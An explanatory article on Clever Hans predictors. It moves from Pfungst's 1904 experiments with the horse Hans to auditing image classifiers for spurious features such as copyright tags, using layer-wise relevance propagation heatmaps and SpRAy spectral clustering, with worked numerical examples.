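# Clever Hans predictors: finding models that are right for the wrong reason with relevance propagation and spectral clustering

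## Why a model can score well for the wrong reason

A Clever Hans predictor is a machine-learning model whose good score depends on a spurious feature, meaning something in the input that correlates with the right answer in the data but is not what the task is about. For example, a model that is supposed to recognise horses might respond to a copyright tag that one photo archive prints on its pictures. It gives right answers as long as the tag and horses appear together. The name comes from a horse that many people in Berlin in 1904 believed could do arithmetic. Nearly all its answers were correct, and the psychologist who worked out what produced them faced much the same problem as someone who audits a model today.

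### The horse and the questioner

Wilhelm von Osten, a former mathematics teacher, showed his horse Hans every day in a courtyard in the north of Berlin and charged nothing. Hans answered questions by tapping his right forefoot. When someone asked him to add 2/5 and 1/2, he tapped 9 and then 10. He also appeared to read German, tell the time and work out which weekday a date fell on. Experienced educators put him at about the level of a child of 13 or 14.

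The obvious suspicion of fraud was hard to support. Pfungst, one of the psychologists who later investigated, counted in *Clever Hans* (1911) about forty people who had got answers from the horse more or less readily, some of them while von Osten was away. Professional trainers looked for signals and found none. In September 1904 a commission of thirteen men investigated only whether the questioners were using tricks, and found that they were not. Carl Stumpf, the psychologist who had called for the commission, later complained that many people took this for a finding that Hans could think.

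More correct answers at ordinary exhibitions would not have shown whether Hans could add or stopped tapping when he saw some sign that the questioner expected him to stop. Either way, he would tap 7 for 3 plus 4, because the questioner at an ordinary exhibition knew the answer. The investigators needed a situation in which the two explanations predicted different answers.

Pfungst tested the horse Hans on questions whose answers the questioner didn't know. He showed Hans cards with numbers that nobody else present could see. Hans was right in 8% of these 49 tests, compared with 98% of 42 tests in which the questioner knew the number. For addition, von Osten whispered one number into the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so that only Hans could know the sum. Hans got 3 of 31 right. When the two men repeated each problem knowing the total, he got 29 of 31. They alternated the two kinds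 of trial, so it was hard to blame the failures on a tired or sulky horse.

Hans's admirers explained such failures by saying that he noticed when a questioner didn't know the answer and lost respect for that person. The ignorance test alone doesn't refute this excuse, weak as it is, so it mattered that Pfungst also looked for the cue itself. With large blinders on, Hans answered 2 of 35 questions correctly when he could not see the questioner, and 89% of 56 when he could. Earlier trials with smaller blinders were less clear. In 39 of the 108, nobody could tell whether Hans had looked past the edge, and he answered 72% of those 39 correctly. Anyone who counted them as trials in which he couldn't see the questioner would have wrongly concluded that he didn't need to.

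The cue was a movement of the questioner's head and body. People leaned forward slightly after asking a question, and Hans began to tap. When he reached the number they had in mind, they jerked their heads up slightly, and he stopped. They did not know they were doing this. Pfungst then made the movements on purpose. He asked for 13 but stayed bent until he had counted 20, and Hans tapped 20. He asked for 3 plus 4 but stayed bent until 14, and Hans tapped 14. Twenty-six such tests went the same way. Loss of respect for the questioner would not explain why Hans followed his posture so exactly.

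### Classifiers, test sets and scores

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to a category, such as "horse" or "car" for a photograph. Many image classifiers are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by a set of weights, adds up the results and passes the sum through a fixed function to the next layer. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs match the labels that people have given to a large number of example images. It settles on some combination of pixels that separates the images labeled "horse" from the others. No one specifies what a horse looks like, and no step in training checks whether that combination has anything to do with the animal.

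A large network could do well on its examples by memorising them. Developers guard against this by randomly dividing their labelled images into a training set, from which the model learns, and a test set, which it sees only when they measure its performance. A benchmark is a public dataset with an agreed test set and measure, so that researchers can compare their models. The simplest measure is accuracy, the share of images that the model classifies correctly. For a model that detects horses, precision is the share of the images it labels "horse" that do show one, and recall is the share of the horse images that it finds. Average precision combines the two. The evaluator sorts the images by the model's score for "horse", goes down the list, notes the precision so far at each real horse, and averages these values over all the horses. A model that ranks every horse above every image without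 one gets 100%.

The random split catches memorising, since a memorised answer doesn't help with a new image, but it misses spurious features because it gives the training and test sets roughly the same mixture of everything in the collection. That includes artifacts, which are spurious features that come from the way people collected or processed the data, such as a tag, a watermark or a padded border. If a fifth of the horse photographs have a copyright tag, about a fifth of those in each set will have it, so a rule that relies on the tag will work as well on unseen images as on seen ones.

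Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, demonstrated this with pictures of stars and moons. In their training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules fit these data: classifying by shape, by the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller) or by location. A small neural network did very well on new images of the same sort, but its performance fell to random guessing on images where location no longer went with the category, so it had learned location. The first test could not have revealed this, because all three rules do well on it. A larger dataset won't necessarily fix the problem. Geirhos and colleagues point out that very large datasets still contain systematic biases, and a random split copies these into the test set.

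"Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks" defines a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on standard benchmarks but fails under more challenging conditions, and lists the Clever Hans effect among the older names for related work. By this definition, a Clever Hans predictor is a model that has learned a shortcut.

Some spurious features reflect real patterns in the world rather than artifacts of the dataset. Cows usually stand on grass, so a model that detects grass will find many cows but miss one on a beach. Whether a feature is spurious also depends on the task. The copyright tag would be the right feature to use in a program that sorts photographs by the archive they came from. A person has to specify which features are valid for the task, because neither the training images nor the test score contains that information.

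### An invented example

In a made-up collection of 1,000 images, 100 show horses. Twenty of the horse images have a copyright tag, and no other image has one. A crude rule would be to answer "horse" if an image has a tag and "not a horse" otherwise.

The rule picks out 20 images, all of them horses, so its precision is 20/20, or 100%. It misses the other 80 horses, so its recall is 20/100, or 20%. It is right about the 20 tagged horses and all 900 images without a horse, so its accuracy is 920/1,000, or 92%. If a random split into 800 training images and 200 test images puts the same share of tagged and untagged horses in each part, the rule gets the same figures on both, and they change only if the tags change.

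| Images | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training set: 800 images, 80 horses, 16 with a tag | 92% | 100% | 20% |
| Test set: 200 images, 20 horses, 4 with a tag | 92% | 100% | 20% |
| 1,000 new images, 100 horses, no tags anywhere | 90% | undefined | 0% |
| 1,000 new images, 100 horses, a tag on every image | 10% | 10% | 100% |

Without tags the rule finds no horses, yet its accuracy drops by only two points, because horses are rare in the collection and a program that never answers "horse" is right nine times out of ten. The rule scores much lower on average precision. If the 980 untagged images follow the 20 tagged ones in random order, its average precision on the original images is about a third, compared with about a tenth for a random ranking of all the images.

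A recall of 20% would make anyone suspicious, but a real model can combine a spurious feature with genuine ones. Suppose one model recognises three-quarters of the horses by their shape and makes no false alarms, so its recall is 75%. A second model does the same but also responds to the tag. It finds all 20 tagged horses and 60 of the other 80, so its recall is 80%, and the whole difference comes from the tag. Choosing by test score would therefore select the worse model, because the second is no better on photographs without tags and classifies a photograph of a car with a tag as a horse.

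### What the 2019 paper set out to show

Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, applied the horse's name to models of this kind. They wanted to show that validating a model requires checking what its decisions are based on, as well as measuring its test error or game score. They examined how image classifiers and Atari-playing programs that performed very well got their results. The strategies ranged from sensible to what people would call cheating. In the best-known case, an image classifier relied on a source tag, a line of copyright text on about a fifth of the horse images in the PASCAL VOC 2007 benchmark.

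Lapuschkin and colleagues rely largely on heatmaps as evidence. A heatmap gives each pixel of an image a number for how much it contributed to the model's output and displays these numbers as a picture. If the high values lie on the horse and its rider, the model is probably using the horse and rider. If they lie in the corner where the tag is, the model may be using the tag instead. Because studying thousands of heatmaps one by one is impractical, they also proposed Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), which groups similar heatmaps for a person to inspect.

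A handful of examples cannot show how common such models are. In a 2019 press release from the Singapore University of Technology and Design, *How intelligent is artificial intelligence?*, Klaus-Robert Müller, one of the paper's senior researchers, called it "quite conceivable" that about half of the AI systems then in use relied on Clever Hans strategies. The release includes no count to support that figure, so it's best read as a guess from someone who had studied a number of models closely.

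In *Gazing into Clever Hans machines*, a commentary on the paper, the computer scientist José Hernández-Orallo (2019) compared the new tools to the way people read each other's eyes. People infer much about what others intend from where they look, and researchers would like to learn similarly how a machine solves a problem, for example by finding which part of an image it attends to. The comparison also suggests a limit. We can see that a person is looking at a clock without knowing whether they are reading the time or admiring the case. Similarly, a heatmap with high values on a horse's head doesn't show what information the model takes from it.

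According to *Twenty Years Beyond the Turing Test* (Hernández-Orallo, 2020), researchers often find that a system has reached superhuman performance through shortcuts or tricks, and they usually respond by replacing the benchmark with a more complex one. The new benchmark may well be harder, but it doesn't show what an existing model relies on, and its data can have artifacts of its own.

An audit of the model itself starts with single predictions. The auditor computes a heatmap for each of many images and first looks at them separately, because an average can hide important differences. Lapuschkin and colleagues found that one ship image had its high values on the sails and another on the wheelhouse, while the average over all the ships merely highlighted the middle of the picture. The auditor then groups the heatmaps to reveal strategies that the model uses on only a few dozen images out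 of thousands. If a group has its high values in an odd place, the auditor can test the suspicion by cutting the tag out of horse photographs, or pasting it onto a photograph of a car, and seeing whether the output changes. Pfungst did something similar when he stayed bent over to see whether Hans would go on tapping. If the suspicion holds up, the auditor repairs the data or the model, then checks again with new heatmaps and with test images in which the spurious feature no longer goes with the label, since using that feature would still raise a model's score on the original test set.

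## Tracing one prediction back to its pixels

To find out why a model labelled an image "horse", an auditor can try to divide the score for that class among the pixels. This is easy for a linear model, because the score is a constant plus each input value times a fixed weight, and each of those products is that input's contribution. A neural network applies many such sums in sequence, with non-linear functions between them, so no single weight connects a pixel to the score.

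In *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) proposed layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), a way to divide a classifier's score among the pixels of an image. LRP first runs the image through the network and stores the output of every neuron. It then goes backward from the score, one layer at a time, and splits each neuron's relevance (its share of the score) among the neurons that fed into it. At the end, each pixel has its own relevance.

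### Conservation and the basic rule

The main constraint on LRP is conservation, which means that the relevances in each layer must add up to the model's score. If the score is 8, the relevances of all the pixels sum to 8, and an auditor can add up the relevances in one corner of the image to see how much of the 8 that corner received. The score is usually the network's output before softmax, a final step that turns the scores for all classes into probabilities. *Explaining the unique nature of individual gait patterns with deep learning*, which applied LRP to recordings of people walking, removed the softmax to use this score.

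Conservation alone doesn't make an explanation sensible. Bach and colleagues give the example of a rule that splits a linear model's score in proportion to the absolute size of each term. The shares add up to the score, but they all have the same sign as the score, so when the score is positive, even an input that lowered it looks like evidence for the class. They therefore treat LRP as a set of constraints that several rules can satisfy.

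The basic rule follows what happened on the way forward. Neuron i has the output xᵢ, and wᵢⱼ is the weight on its connection to neuron j in the next layer. Neuron i therefore adds zᵢⱼ = xᵢwᵢⱼ to the input of neuron j. Going backward, neuron i gets the same fraction of neuron j's relevance:

Rᵢ←ⱼ = (zᵢⱼ / Σₖ zₖⱼ) · Rⱼ

The sum runs over all the neurons k that feed into j. Most neurons feed into several others, so LRP finds neuron i's total relevance by adding up the relevance it gets from each of them, Rᵢ = Σⱼ Rᵢ←ⱼ. It repeats this for each layer until it reaches the pixels.

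The non-linear function doesn't appear in the formula. It affects how large a neuron's output is, and so how much relevance the neuron gets from the layer above, but not how LRP splits that relevance among the neuron's inputs. LRP can therefore handle functions that have no derivative. Max-pooling layers, which keep only the largest output in a small group of neurons, need a special rule. Lapuschkin and colleagues gave all the relevance to the neuron with that output.

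Many neurons also have a bias, a constant that the network adds to their input. In the 2015 version of the rule, the denominator includes the bias, so the bias absorbs some of the relevance. If the inputs contribute −1 and 4 and the bias adds 1, the inputs together get three-quarters of the neuron's relevance. The 2019 paper's formula leaves the bias out of the denominator, so the inputs get all of it.

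### A network small enough to do by hand

An example network has two inputs, where x₁ = 1 measures how much of a horse is visible and x₂ = 2 measures how clearly a source tag shows. Its two hidden neurons use the ReLU function, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. The network has no biases.

- h₁ = ReLU(2·x₁) = 2
- h₂ = ReLU(−x₁ + 2·x₂) = ReLU(−1 + 4) = 3
- score = h₁ + 2·h₂ = 2 + 6 = 8

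The backward pass starts with a relevance of 8 at the output. h₁ contributed 2 to the score and h₂ contributed 6, so those are their relevances. Only the horse feeds into h₁, so the horse gets all of h₁'s relevance. The horse contributed −1 to h₂ and the tag contributed 4, for a total of 3. The horse's share of h₂'s relevance is therefore −1/3 of 6, or −2, and the tag's share is 4/3 of 6, or 8. In total, the horse gets 2 − 2 = 0 and the tag gets 8.

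Another rule counts only positive contributions. It gives the same 2 and 6 to the hidden neurons, but the tag now gets all of h₂'s relevance because the horse's contribution there was negative. The horse ends up with 2 and the tag with 6. Both rules give totals of 8 for the same network and image, but an auditor using the basic rule would think the model ignores the horse, while one using this rule would think a quarter of the score comes from the horse.

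### Which rule for which layer

The table applies several common rules to this network. In every row the hidden neurons have relevances of 2 and 6, and the rule determines only how it passes this relevance to the inputs. The plus and minus signs in the formulas stand for positive and negative contributions.

| Rule | Share of Rⱼ that input i gets | Horse | Tag | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | zᵢⱼ / Σzₖⱼ | 0 | 8 | 8 |
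| Epsilon, ε = 1 | zᵢⱼ / (Σzₖⱼ + ε·sign(Σzₖⱼ)) | −0.17 | 6 | 5.83 |
| Alpha-beta, α = 1, β = 0 | α·zᵢⱼ⁺/Σzₖⱼ⁺ + β·zᵢⱼ⁻/Σzₖⱼ⁻ | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| Alpha-beta, α = 2, β = −1 | same formula | −4 | 12 | 8 |
| W-squared | wᵢⱼ² / Σwₖⱼ² | 3.2 | 4.8 | 8 |
| Flat | 1 / number of inputs | 5 | 3 | 8 |

Under the basic rule, when large positive and negative contributions to a neuron nearly cancel, the denominator is close to zero and the shares become enormous. The epsilon rule adds ε to move the denominator away from zero, but some relevance disappears, and a very large ε absorbs nearly all of it. *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods* used ε = 1 on the last layer of a network that classifies images of tissue. That layer is fully connected, so each of its neurons takes input from every neuron in the previous layer.

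For the convolutional layers, which apply the same small filters all over the image, the tissue study used the alpha-beta rule. This rule treats positive and negative contributions separately, with weights α and β that add up to 1. (Some papers put a minus sign in the formula, so they write the table's β = −1 as β = 1.) It suits ReLU networks because a ReLU never outputs a negative number, so between hidden layers a positive weight always excites the next neuron and a negative one always inhibits it. Lapuschkin and colleagues used α = 2 and β = −1 throughout their neural network for PASCAL VOC, and α = 1 and β = 0 for their Atari agents. The table's row for α = 2 applies the formula only to h₂. Nothing inhibits h₁, so the formula would double its relevance and break conservation. Instead, the horse gets h₁'s relevance of 2, as before.

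The Atari agents needed a different rule for the pixels. Black pixels have the value 0 in these games, so their contribution xᵢwᵢⱼ is always 0 and the alpha-beta rule gives them no relevance, even if an empty area matters to the agent. The w-squared rule uses only the weights, so black pixels can get relevance too. But it splits a neuron's relevance the same way for every image, so any difference between two heatmaps must come from the layers above.

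The flat rule is the crudest of the group because it gives every input an equal share. In the table, it even assigns more relevance to the horse than to the tag. It is mainly useful for steps that have no weights to guide the split, a common situation outside neural networks.

### A classifier that isn't a neural network

The classifier that relied on source tags in PASCAL VOC was a Fisher vector classifier, an older design. It computes tens of thousands of local descriptors, each a list of numbers that summarises the edges in one small patch of the image. A Gaussian mixture model, fitted beforehand to descriptors from the training images, represents 256 typical patches. The Fisher vector records how the image's descriptors differ from these typical patches. The classifier computes one Fisher vector for the whole image and one for each of seven smaller areas, then joins them into a list of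 more than 300,000 numbers. A linear support vector machine (SVM) computes the score by multiplying each number by a learned weight and adding up the results.

Bach, Montavon and colleagues (2015), in *Analyzing Classifiers*, extended LRP to this design in three steps:

1. The SVM is linear, so each number in the Fisher vector gets its own term in the sum, plus an equal share of the constant.
2. Each of those numbers is a sum over descriptors. LRP splits its relevance among the descriptors in proportion to what they added, using the epsilon rule.
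3. Each descriptor's relevance goes in equal parts to all the pixels in its patch. A pixel's relevance is the sum of what it gets from every patch that covers it.

The epsilon rule matters in the second step because descriptors can add positive or negative amounts that cancel. To choose ε, the researchers ranked each image's descriptors by relevance and replaced the top 10,000, in batches of 100, with random descriptors from the mixture model. A good ranking should make the score fall quickly. ε = 100 did best among the versions they compared, so they used it from then on. It breaks conservation, so the pixel relevances in these heatmaps don't add up exactly to the score.

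The third step makes the heatmaps coarser than a neural network's. A network has a separate weight for each connection between a pixel and a neuron, but a descriptor is a statistic of its whole patch, so LRP can't separate the contributions of the pixels within it. Bach, Binder and colleagues saw this effect earlier in a similar classifier they had trained to distinguish images with polygons from images with only circles or nothing. Some of its patches were 36 pixels wide, and in the heatmaps, empty pixels near a shape took on the shape's colour. A heatmap this coarse can show that the corner with the copyright text matters, but not which letters do.

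### Relevance and the gradient

A gradient measures how much the score would change if an input changed slightly. Researchers often draw gradients as heatmaps too, which is called sensitivity analysis. In the small network, raising the tag by 0.1 raises h₂ by 0.2 and the score by 0.4, so the gradient for the tag is 4. Raising the horse by 0.1 adds 0.2 to the score through h₁ and subtracts 0.2 through h₂, so the gradient for the horse is 0.

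If the tag is fainter, with x₂ = 0.6, then h₂ is 0.2 and the score is 2.4. The gradient for the tag is still 4, because a small change would have the same effect, but its relevance under the basic rule drops from 8 to 2.4. Relevance depends on how much of the tag is in the image, while the gradient only measures how the score would change with slightly more or less of it. In the gradient maps that Lapuschkin and colleagues made for the Breakout agent, the high values lay around the ball rather than on it.

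In a ReLU network without biases, however, LRP's basic rule gives exactly the gradient times the input, which here is 0 × 1 = 0 for the horse and 4 × 2 = 8 for the tag. LRP therefore takes little compute with ordinary training software. For example, *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) computes the epsilon rule in one backward pass, as the input times a modified gradient.

Bach and colleagues objected to using the plain gradient because it isn't directly related to the score. They wanted to explain why an image scored above zero, their threshold for "the object is present", but the gradient may point towards an even higher score instead of towards that threshold. They also considered a Taylor decomposition, which picks a second image that scores exactly zero and approximates the difference between the two scores with the gradient at that image. Unlike LRP, this method needs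 a second image, and a suitable one is hard to find. The nearest one may look identical to the original, while a search along the line to an image of another class may end at one that doesn't resemble a real photograph.

These numbers don't have to match the change in score when an input is removed. Without the tag (x₂ = 0), the small network's score falls by 6, from 8 to 2. Without the horse (x₁ = 0), h₁ falls to 0 but h₂ rises to 4, and the score stays at 8. The basic rule gets the horse right and overstates the tag, while the positive-only rule does the reverse. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) is about the same kind of mismatch in larger models. An auditor can therefore use a heatmap to choose which part of the image to remove, but still has to remove it to measure its effect.

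### Transformers and current software

Transformers, the networks behind today's large language models, are harder to explain with these rules. A transformer splits its input into tokens, such as pieces of words or patches of an image. Its attention layers update each token with a weighted sum of information from the others. These weights depend on the input, so a token can affect the result both through its content and by changing the weights. The basic rule is designed for fixed weights and doesn't specify how to divide the relevance between these two effects.

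Early versions of LRP for transformers covered only part of the network. *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019) used LRP to rank attention heads, the units in an attention layer that each compute their own weights, and stopped the backward pass there. *XAI for Transformers* (2022) attributed unreliable explanations mainly to the attention heads and to LayerNorm, a step that rescales each token's values, and proposed a more stable way to pass relevance through both. According to *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025), early implementations still skipped the blocks of ordinary neurons between the attention layers. The rule for the non-linear function in those blocks gives its input the same relevance as its output.

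Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, provided relevance propagation rules for the whole transformer. Their method assigns relevance to internal representations as well as the input, and they report that it takes about as much computation as one backward pass. In tests on the language models LLaMa 2, Mixtral 8x7b and Flan-T5 and on vision transformers, they found it more faithful to the models than the alternatives. They also released a library, LRP-eXplains-Transformers. The rules are still under discussion, and *Revisiting LRP* (2025) argues that explanations of transformers also need to assign relevance to each token's position.

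Researchers still use and extend LRP. *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* (2026) uses the AttnLRP rules to calculate the relevance of each token in language models that also take images, to reduce the false statements they produce. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) presents DynamicLRP, which works on the graph of elementary operations that deep-learning software already records to compute gradients, so developers can apply LRP to a new design without writing rules for each type of layer. Delzer and Bender's *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) uses LRP heatmaps to look for Clever Hans predictors among image classifiers.

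### Reading a heatmap

Most LRP heatmaps show positive relevance in red and negative relevance in blue. Red pixels contributed evidence for the class and blue pixels evidence against it. LRP starts from the score for one class at a time. *What is relevant in a text document?* explains that each possible class in a text classifier has its own set of relevances, so the same word can support one class and count against another.

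A heatmap may lack blue only because of the rule chosen. With α = 1 and β = 0, a positive score never produces negative relevance, however much of the image inhibited the network. The colours can also mislead an auditor who compares images. Software often divides each heatmap by its own largest absolute value, so the strongest pixel looks equally bright whether the score was 8 or 0.1. Bach and colleagues suggest dividing by the maximum over a set of images when relative strength matters.

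Even a careful reading of a heatmap shows only where the evidence lies. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a model that estimates people's ages from photographs. For three faces, the heatmaps all highlighted the area around the eyes. Further analysis suggested that the model had used large irises and round eyes for a child, visible eye whites and eyebrows for a young adult, and wrinkles and a large nose for a person over 60.

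That analysis used concept relevance propagation (CRP), an extension of LRP that makes a separate heatmap for each of the network's internal features. In an image network these features are usually channels, groups of neurons that apply the same filter at different places. CRP runs the same backward pass as LRP but blocks the relevance that would flow through the other channels in the chosen layer. In the small network, the basic rule gives the horse 2 and the tag 0 when the backward pass goes only through h₁, and gives the horse −2 and the tag 8 when it goes only through h₂. These separate results show that the horse raised the score through h₁ and lowered it through h₂. The ordinary heatmap adds them together and shows 0 for the horse, as if the horse had no effect on the score.

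A heatmap for one channel doesn't explain what the channel detects, so Achtibat and colleagues also search a dataset for the images in which the channel was most relevant. They prefer relevance to activation, the strength of the channel's output, because a channel can respond strongly without affecting the prediction much. For a picture of a northern flicker, a kind of woodpecker, the ordinary heatmap highlighted the bird's head. The separate heatmaps pointed to channels for black eyes and a red spot on the head, but the most relevant feature was the dotted texture of the body. The red-spot channel also detected a red stripe in the tail.

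The researchers chose names such as "red spot" themselves after looking at the example images, and they call this interpretation subjective. If a channel's examples all show both red feathers and round shapes, someone has to decide which of the two the channel detects, or test it with new images.

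## Grouping thousands of heatmaps into strategies

A model that relies on an artifact does so only on images that contain it, so its heatmaps for other images can look sensible. Delzer and Bender point out that an auditor may have to check many heatmaps before concluding that a model has no Clever Hans strategy. If a fifth of the images contain the artifact, ten images picked at random will all lack it about 11% of the time. If one image in a hundred contains it, 100 random images will all lack it about 37% of the time.

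An auditor can look at the right heatmaps and still miss a pattern in them. Lapuschkin and colleagues inspected heatmaps for all 20 classes of PASCAL VOC by hand and didn't notice that their neural network used padded borders to recognise some aeroplanes. They found this only when they grouped the heatmaps with SpRAy.

SpRAy uses spectral clustering, an established way to find groups in data by linking similar items and analysing the pattern of links. An auditor applies it to one class at a time:

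1. Compute a heatmap for every image of the class.
2. Shrink the heatmaps to the same small size.
3. Link each heatmap to the ones most similar to it.
4. Write the links as a matrix, the graph Laplacian, and compute its eigenvalues.
5. Look for an eigengap, which suggests how many groups there are, and assign each heatmap to a group.
6. Open the groups and look at the images and heatmaps in them.

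### From heatmaps to a graph

The Fisher vector classifier accepts images of any shape, so its heatmaps differ in size and must be made uniform before they can be compared. Lapuschkin and colleagues divided each heatmap into a 20 × 20 grid and summed the relevance in each cell. For their neural network, which took images of 227 × 227 pixels, this reduced each heatmap from 51,529 numbers to 400.

The distance between two shrunken heatmaps is the square root of the summed squared differences between their cells. Lapuschkin and colleagues linked two heatmaps if either was among the other's k nearest neighbours. They set k to the logarithm of the number of heatmaps, which is about 7 for 1,000 heatmaps if they used the natural logarithm. Every link had a weight of 1, but using the distances between linked heatmaps as weights gave very similar results.

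The link between heatmaps i and j has weight wᵢⱼ, which is 0 if they are not linked. The degree dᵢ is the sum of the weights at heatmap i. The simplest graph Laplacian is L = D − W, where W is the matrix of weights and D has the degrees on its diagonal. Lapuschkin and colleagues used a normalised version, which divides each entry of L by √(dᵢdⱼ). Its eigenvalues lie between 0 and 2, so an auditor can compare them across classes with different numbers of images.

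### Five heatmaps by hand

Suppose that a model's heatmaps A, B and C highlight a horse, while D and E highlight a tag. A, B and C all have links to one another, D has a link to E, and no link joins the two sets. A, B and C therefore have a degree of 2, and D and E have a degree of 1. The normalised Laplacian is:

| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| B | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 | 0 | 0 |
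| C | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| E | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 1 |

An eigenvector of this matrix is a list of five numbers, one per heatmap, that keeps its proportions when the matrix multiplies it. The eigenvalue is the factor by which the multiplication scales the list. For the list (1, 1, 1, 0, 0), the first row gives 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, and the other rows also give 0, so the eigenvalue is 0. The list (0, 0, 0, 1, 1) also has an eigenvalue of 0. Each of these lists marks the members of one group with 1s. Eigenvectors that give different numbers to linked heatmaps have larger eigenvalues. For example, (1, −1, 0, 0, 0) has an eigenvalue of 1.5, and (0, 0, 0, 1, −1) has an eigenvalue of 2.

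The five eigenvalues, from smallest to largest, are 0, 0, 1.5, 1.5 and 2. The number of zeros always equals the number of completely separate groups. Here the eigengap comes after the second eigenvalue, which suggests two strategies.

The eigenvectors also show which group each heatmap belongs to. Writing the two lists for eigenvalue 0 side by side gives each heatmap a pair of coordinates, called its spectral embedding. A, B and C get (1, 0), while D and E get (0, 1). Software scales the lists and may rotate them, but in this example the heatmaps in each group still share the same coordinates. An ordinary clustering algorithm can then assign the heatmaps to groups.

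Groups of real heatmaps are rarely this separate. A horse photograph with a faint tag might produce a heatmap with some relevance on both the horse and the tag. The next table adds one link between C and D to the example.

| Link between C and D | Eigenvalues |
|---|---|
| None | 0, 0, 1.5, 1.5, 2 |
| Weight 0.1 | 0, 0.06, 1.48, 1.5, 1.96 |
| Weight 1 | 0, 0.35, 1.30, 1.5, 1.86 |

Even one link between the two groups connects all five heatmaps, so only one eigenvalue is exactly 0. If that link is weak, the second eigenvalue stays close to 0, and the eigengap still comes after it. When all links have a weight of 1, as in the 2019 settings, two groups are weakly linked if there are few links between them compared with the number inside each.

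The gap between eigenvalues disappears when the clusters overlap enough. Lapuschkin and colleagues illustrated this with random points drawn around four centres, at 2, 4, 6 and 8. When the points had a standard deviation of 0.2, the four smallest eigenvalues were exactly 0. At 0.4 they were no longer all 0, but there was still a clear gap after the fourth. At 0.8 there was no distinct gap, although the points were still drawn around four centres.

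Reading the gap can also take judgement. The eigenvalues for the Fisher vector classifier's horse heatmaps had visible gaps after both the third and the fourth. Lapuschkin and colleagues settled on four strategies, two of which relied on the source tag.

The coloured point clouds in papers on SpRAy usually come from t-SNE, which places the heatmaps on a plane so that similar ones lie close together. It helps people see the groups, but SpRAy doesn't need it to find them. For example, Delzer and Bender used handwritten digits, with half of the zeros coloured red and all the other digits left white. The t-SNE picture of the zeros has two separate clouds, one for zeros that the model recognised by colour and one for zeros that it recognised by shape.

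### Why heatmaps and not images

Clustering the photographs themselves, though simpler, would group them by what they look like. When Lapuschkin and colleagues did this for the horse class, scenes with similar structure and colours ended up near each other, and the largest eigengap came after the first eigenvalue, which suggests a single group. A source tag covers so few pixels that it hardly affects the distance between two photographs, but in a heatmap from a model that relies on the tag, those pixels receive much of the relevance.

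The same photographs also formed a single group when the researchers clustered the neural network's heatmaps. The separate groups appeared only for the Fisher vector classifier, so they reflected how that model used the images and not just what the images contained. But photographs can also form groups that have nothing to do with a model's strategy. The aeroplane images split into planes against a clear blue sky and planes on the ground at airports, and would do so whatever the model had learned.

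Comparing scores isn't a good substitute either. Lapuschkin and colleagues compared the average precision of their Fisher vector classifier and neural network on each class. The scores differed greatly for birds, dogs and sheep, but were similar for horses, boats and aeroplanes, the classes in which SpRAy had revealed odd strategies.

An auditor could also look for images that produce unusual activations inside the model. In *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, Anders, Weber and colleagues (2020) tested one such method, which other researchers had designed to find backdoors. A backdoor is a pattern that an attacker adds to training images along with a false label, so that the model later gives that label to any image with the pattern. Anders and colleagues trained one network after adding a small patch to 25% of the aeroplane images. For a second network, they added the patch to 10% of all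 images and relabelled those "airplane".

The method ranked every backdoor image above every unpatched one, but its ranking of the patched aeroplanes was hardly better than chance. A patched picture of a frog labelled "airplane" is an outlier among aeroplanes because everything except the patch looks like a frog, whereas the network still represents a patched aeroplane as an aeroplane. The researchers took this as a reason to use explanations instead of activations. They didn't run SpRAy on the same two networks, though, so the experiment shows that this method fails on a Clever Hans artifact but not that SpRAy would have found it.

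### Choosing the settings

The groups SpRAy finds can depend on its settings. How much the heatmaps are shrunk seems to matter least. In the 2019 study, grids of 5 × 5, 10 × 10 and 50 × 50 cells gave the same qualitative results as 20 × 20. Smaller heatmaps make the computation faster and the groups less sensitive to small shifts in position. But a cell much larger than an artifact combines the artifact's relevance with that of whatever lies next to it, so an auditor who suspects a small mark near the edge of the object has reason to try a finer grid.

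Shrinking the heatmaps can also remove the artifact if the auditor combines the wrong numbers, such as the relevance of a pixel's red, green and blue values. Software often adds these together before drawing a heatmap. Anders and colleagues kept them separate when they tested SpRAy on coloured digits, because the artifact was the colour itself.

Each heatmap links to k others, so a group can be completely separate only if it has more than k heatmaps. With k = 7, a strategy needs at least eight. In the example with five heatmaps, linking each one to two neighbours would have forced D and E to link to A, B or C. A small k therefore suits a search for rare strategies, but it can also split one strategy into several groups. Anders and colleagues used four neighbours for the coloured digits.

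The choice of layer probably affects the grouping most. An auditor can run LRP's backward pass to the input or stop it at a hidden layer, and cluster the relevances from either. Input heatmaps are easy to read and suit artifacts that always occupy the same pixels. But comparing them cell by cell makes the same tag in two corners look like two strategies, which is presumably why SpRAy put tags in upright and wide photographs into separate groups.

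A hidden layer suits features that move around the image or overlap with others. Delzer and Bender give the example of a background texture and a colour cast, which both cover the whole picture. A heatmap of the pixels can't separate them, but different channels of a deeper layer may respond to each. However, the auditor can't read a deep layer's relevances as a picture, and has to work out what a group has in common from the images in it.

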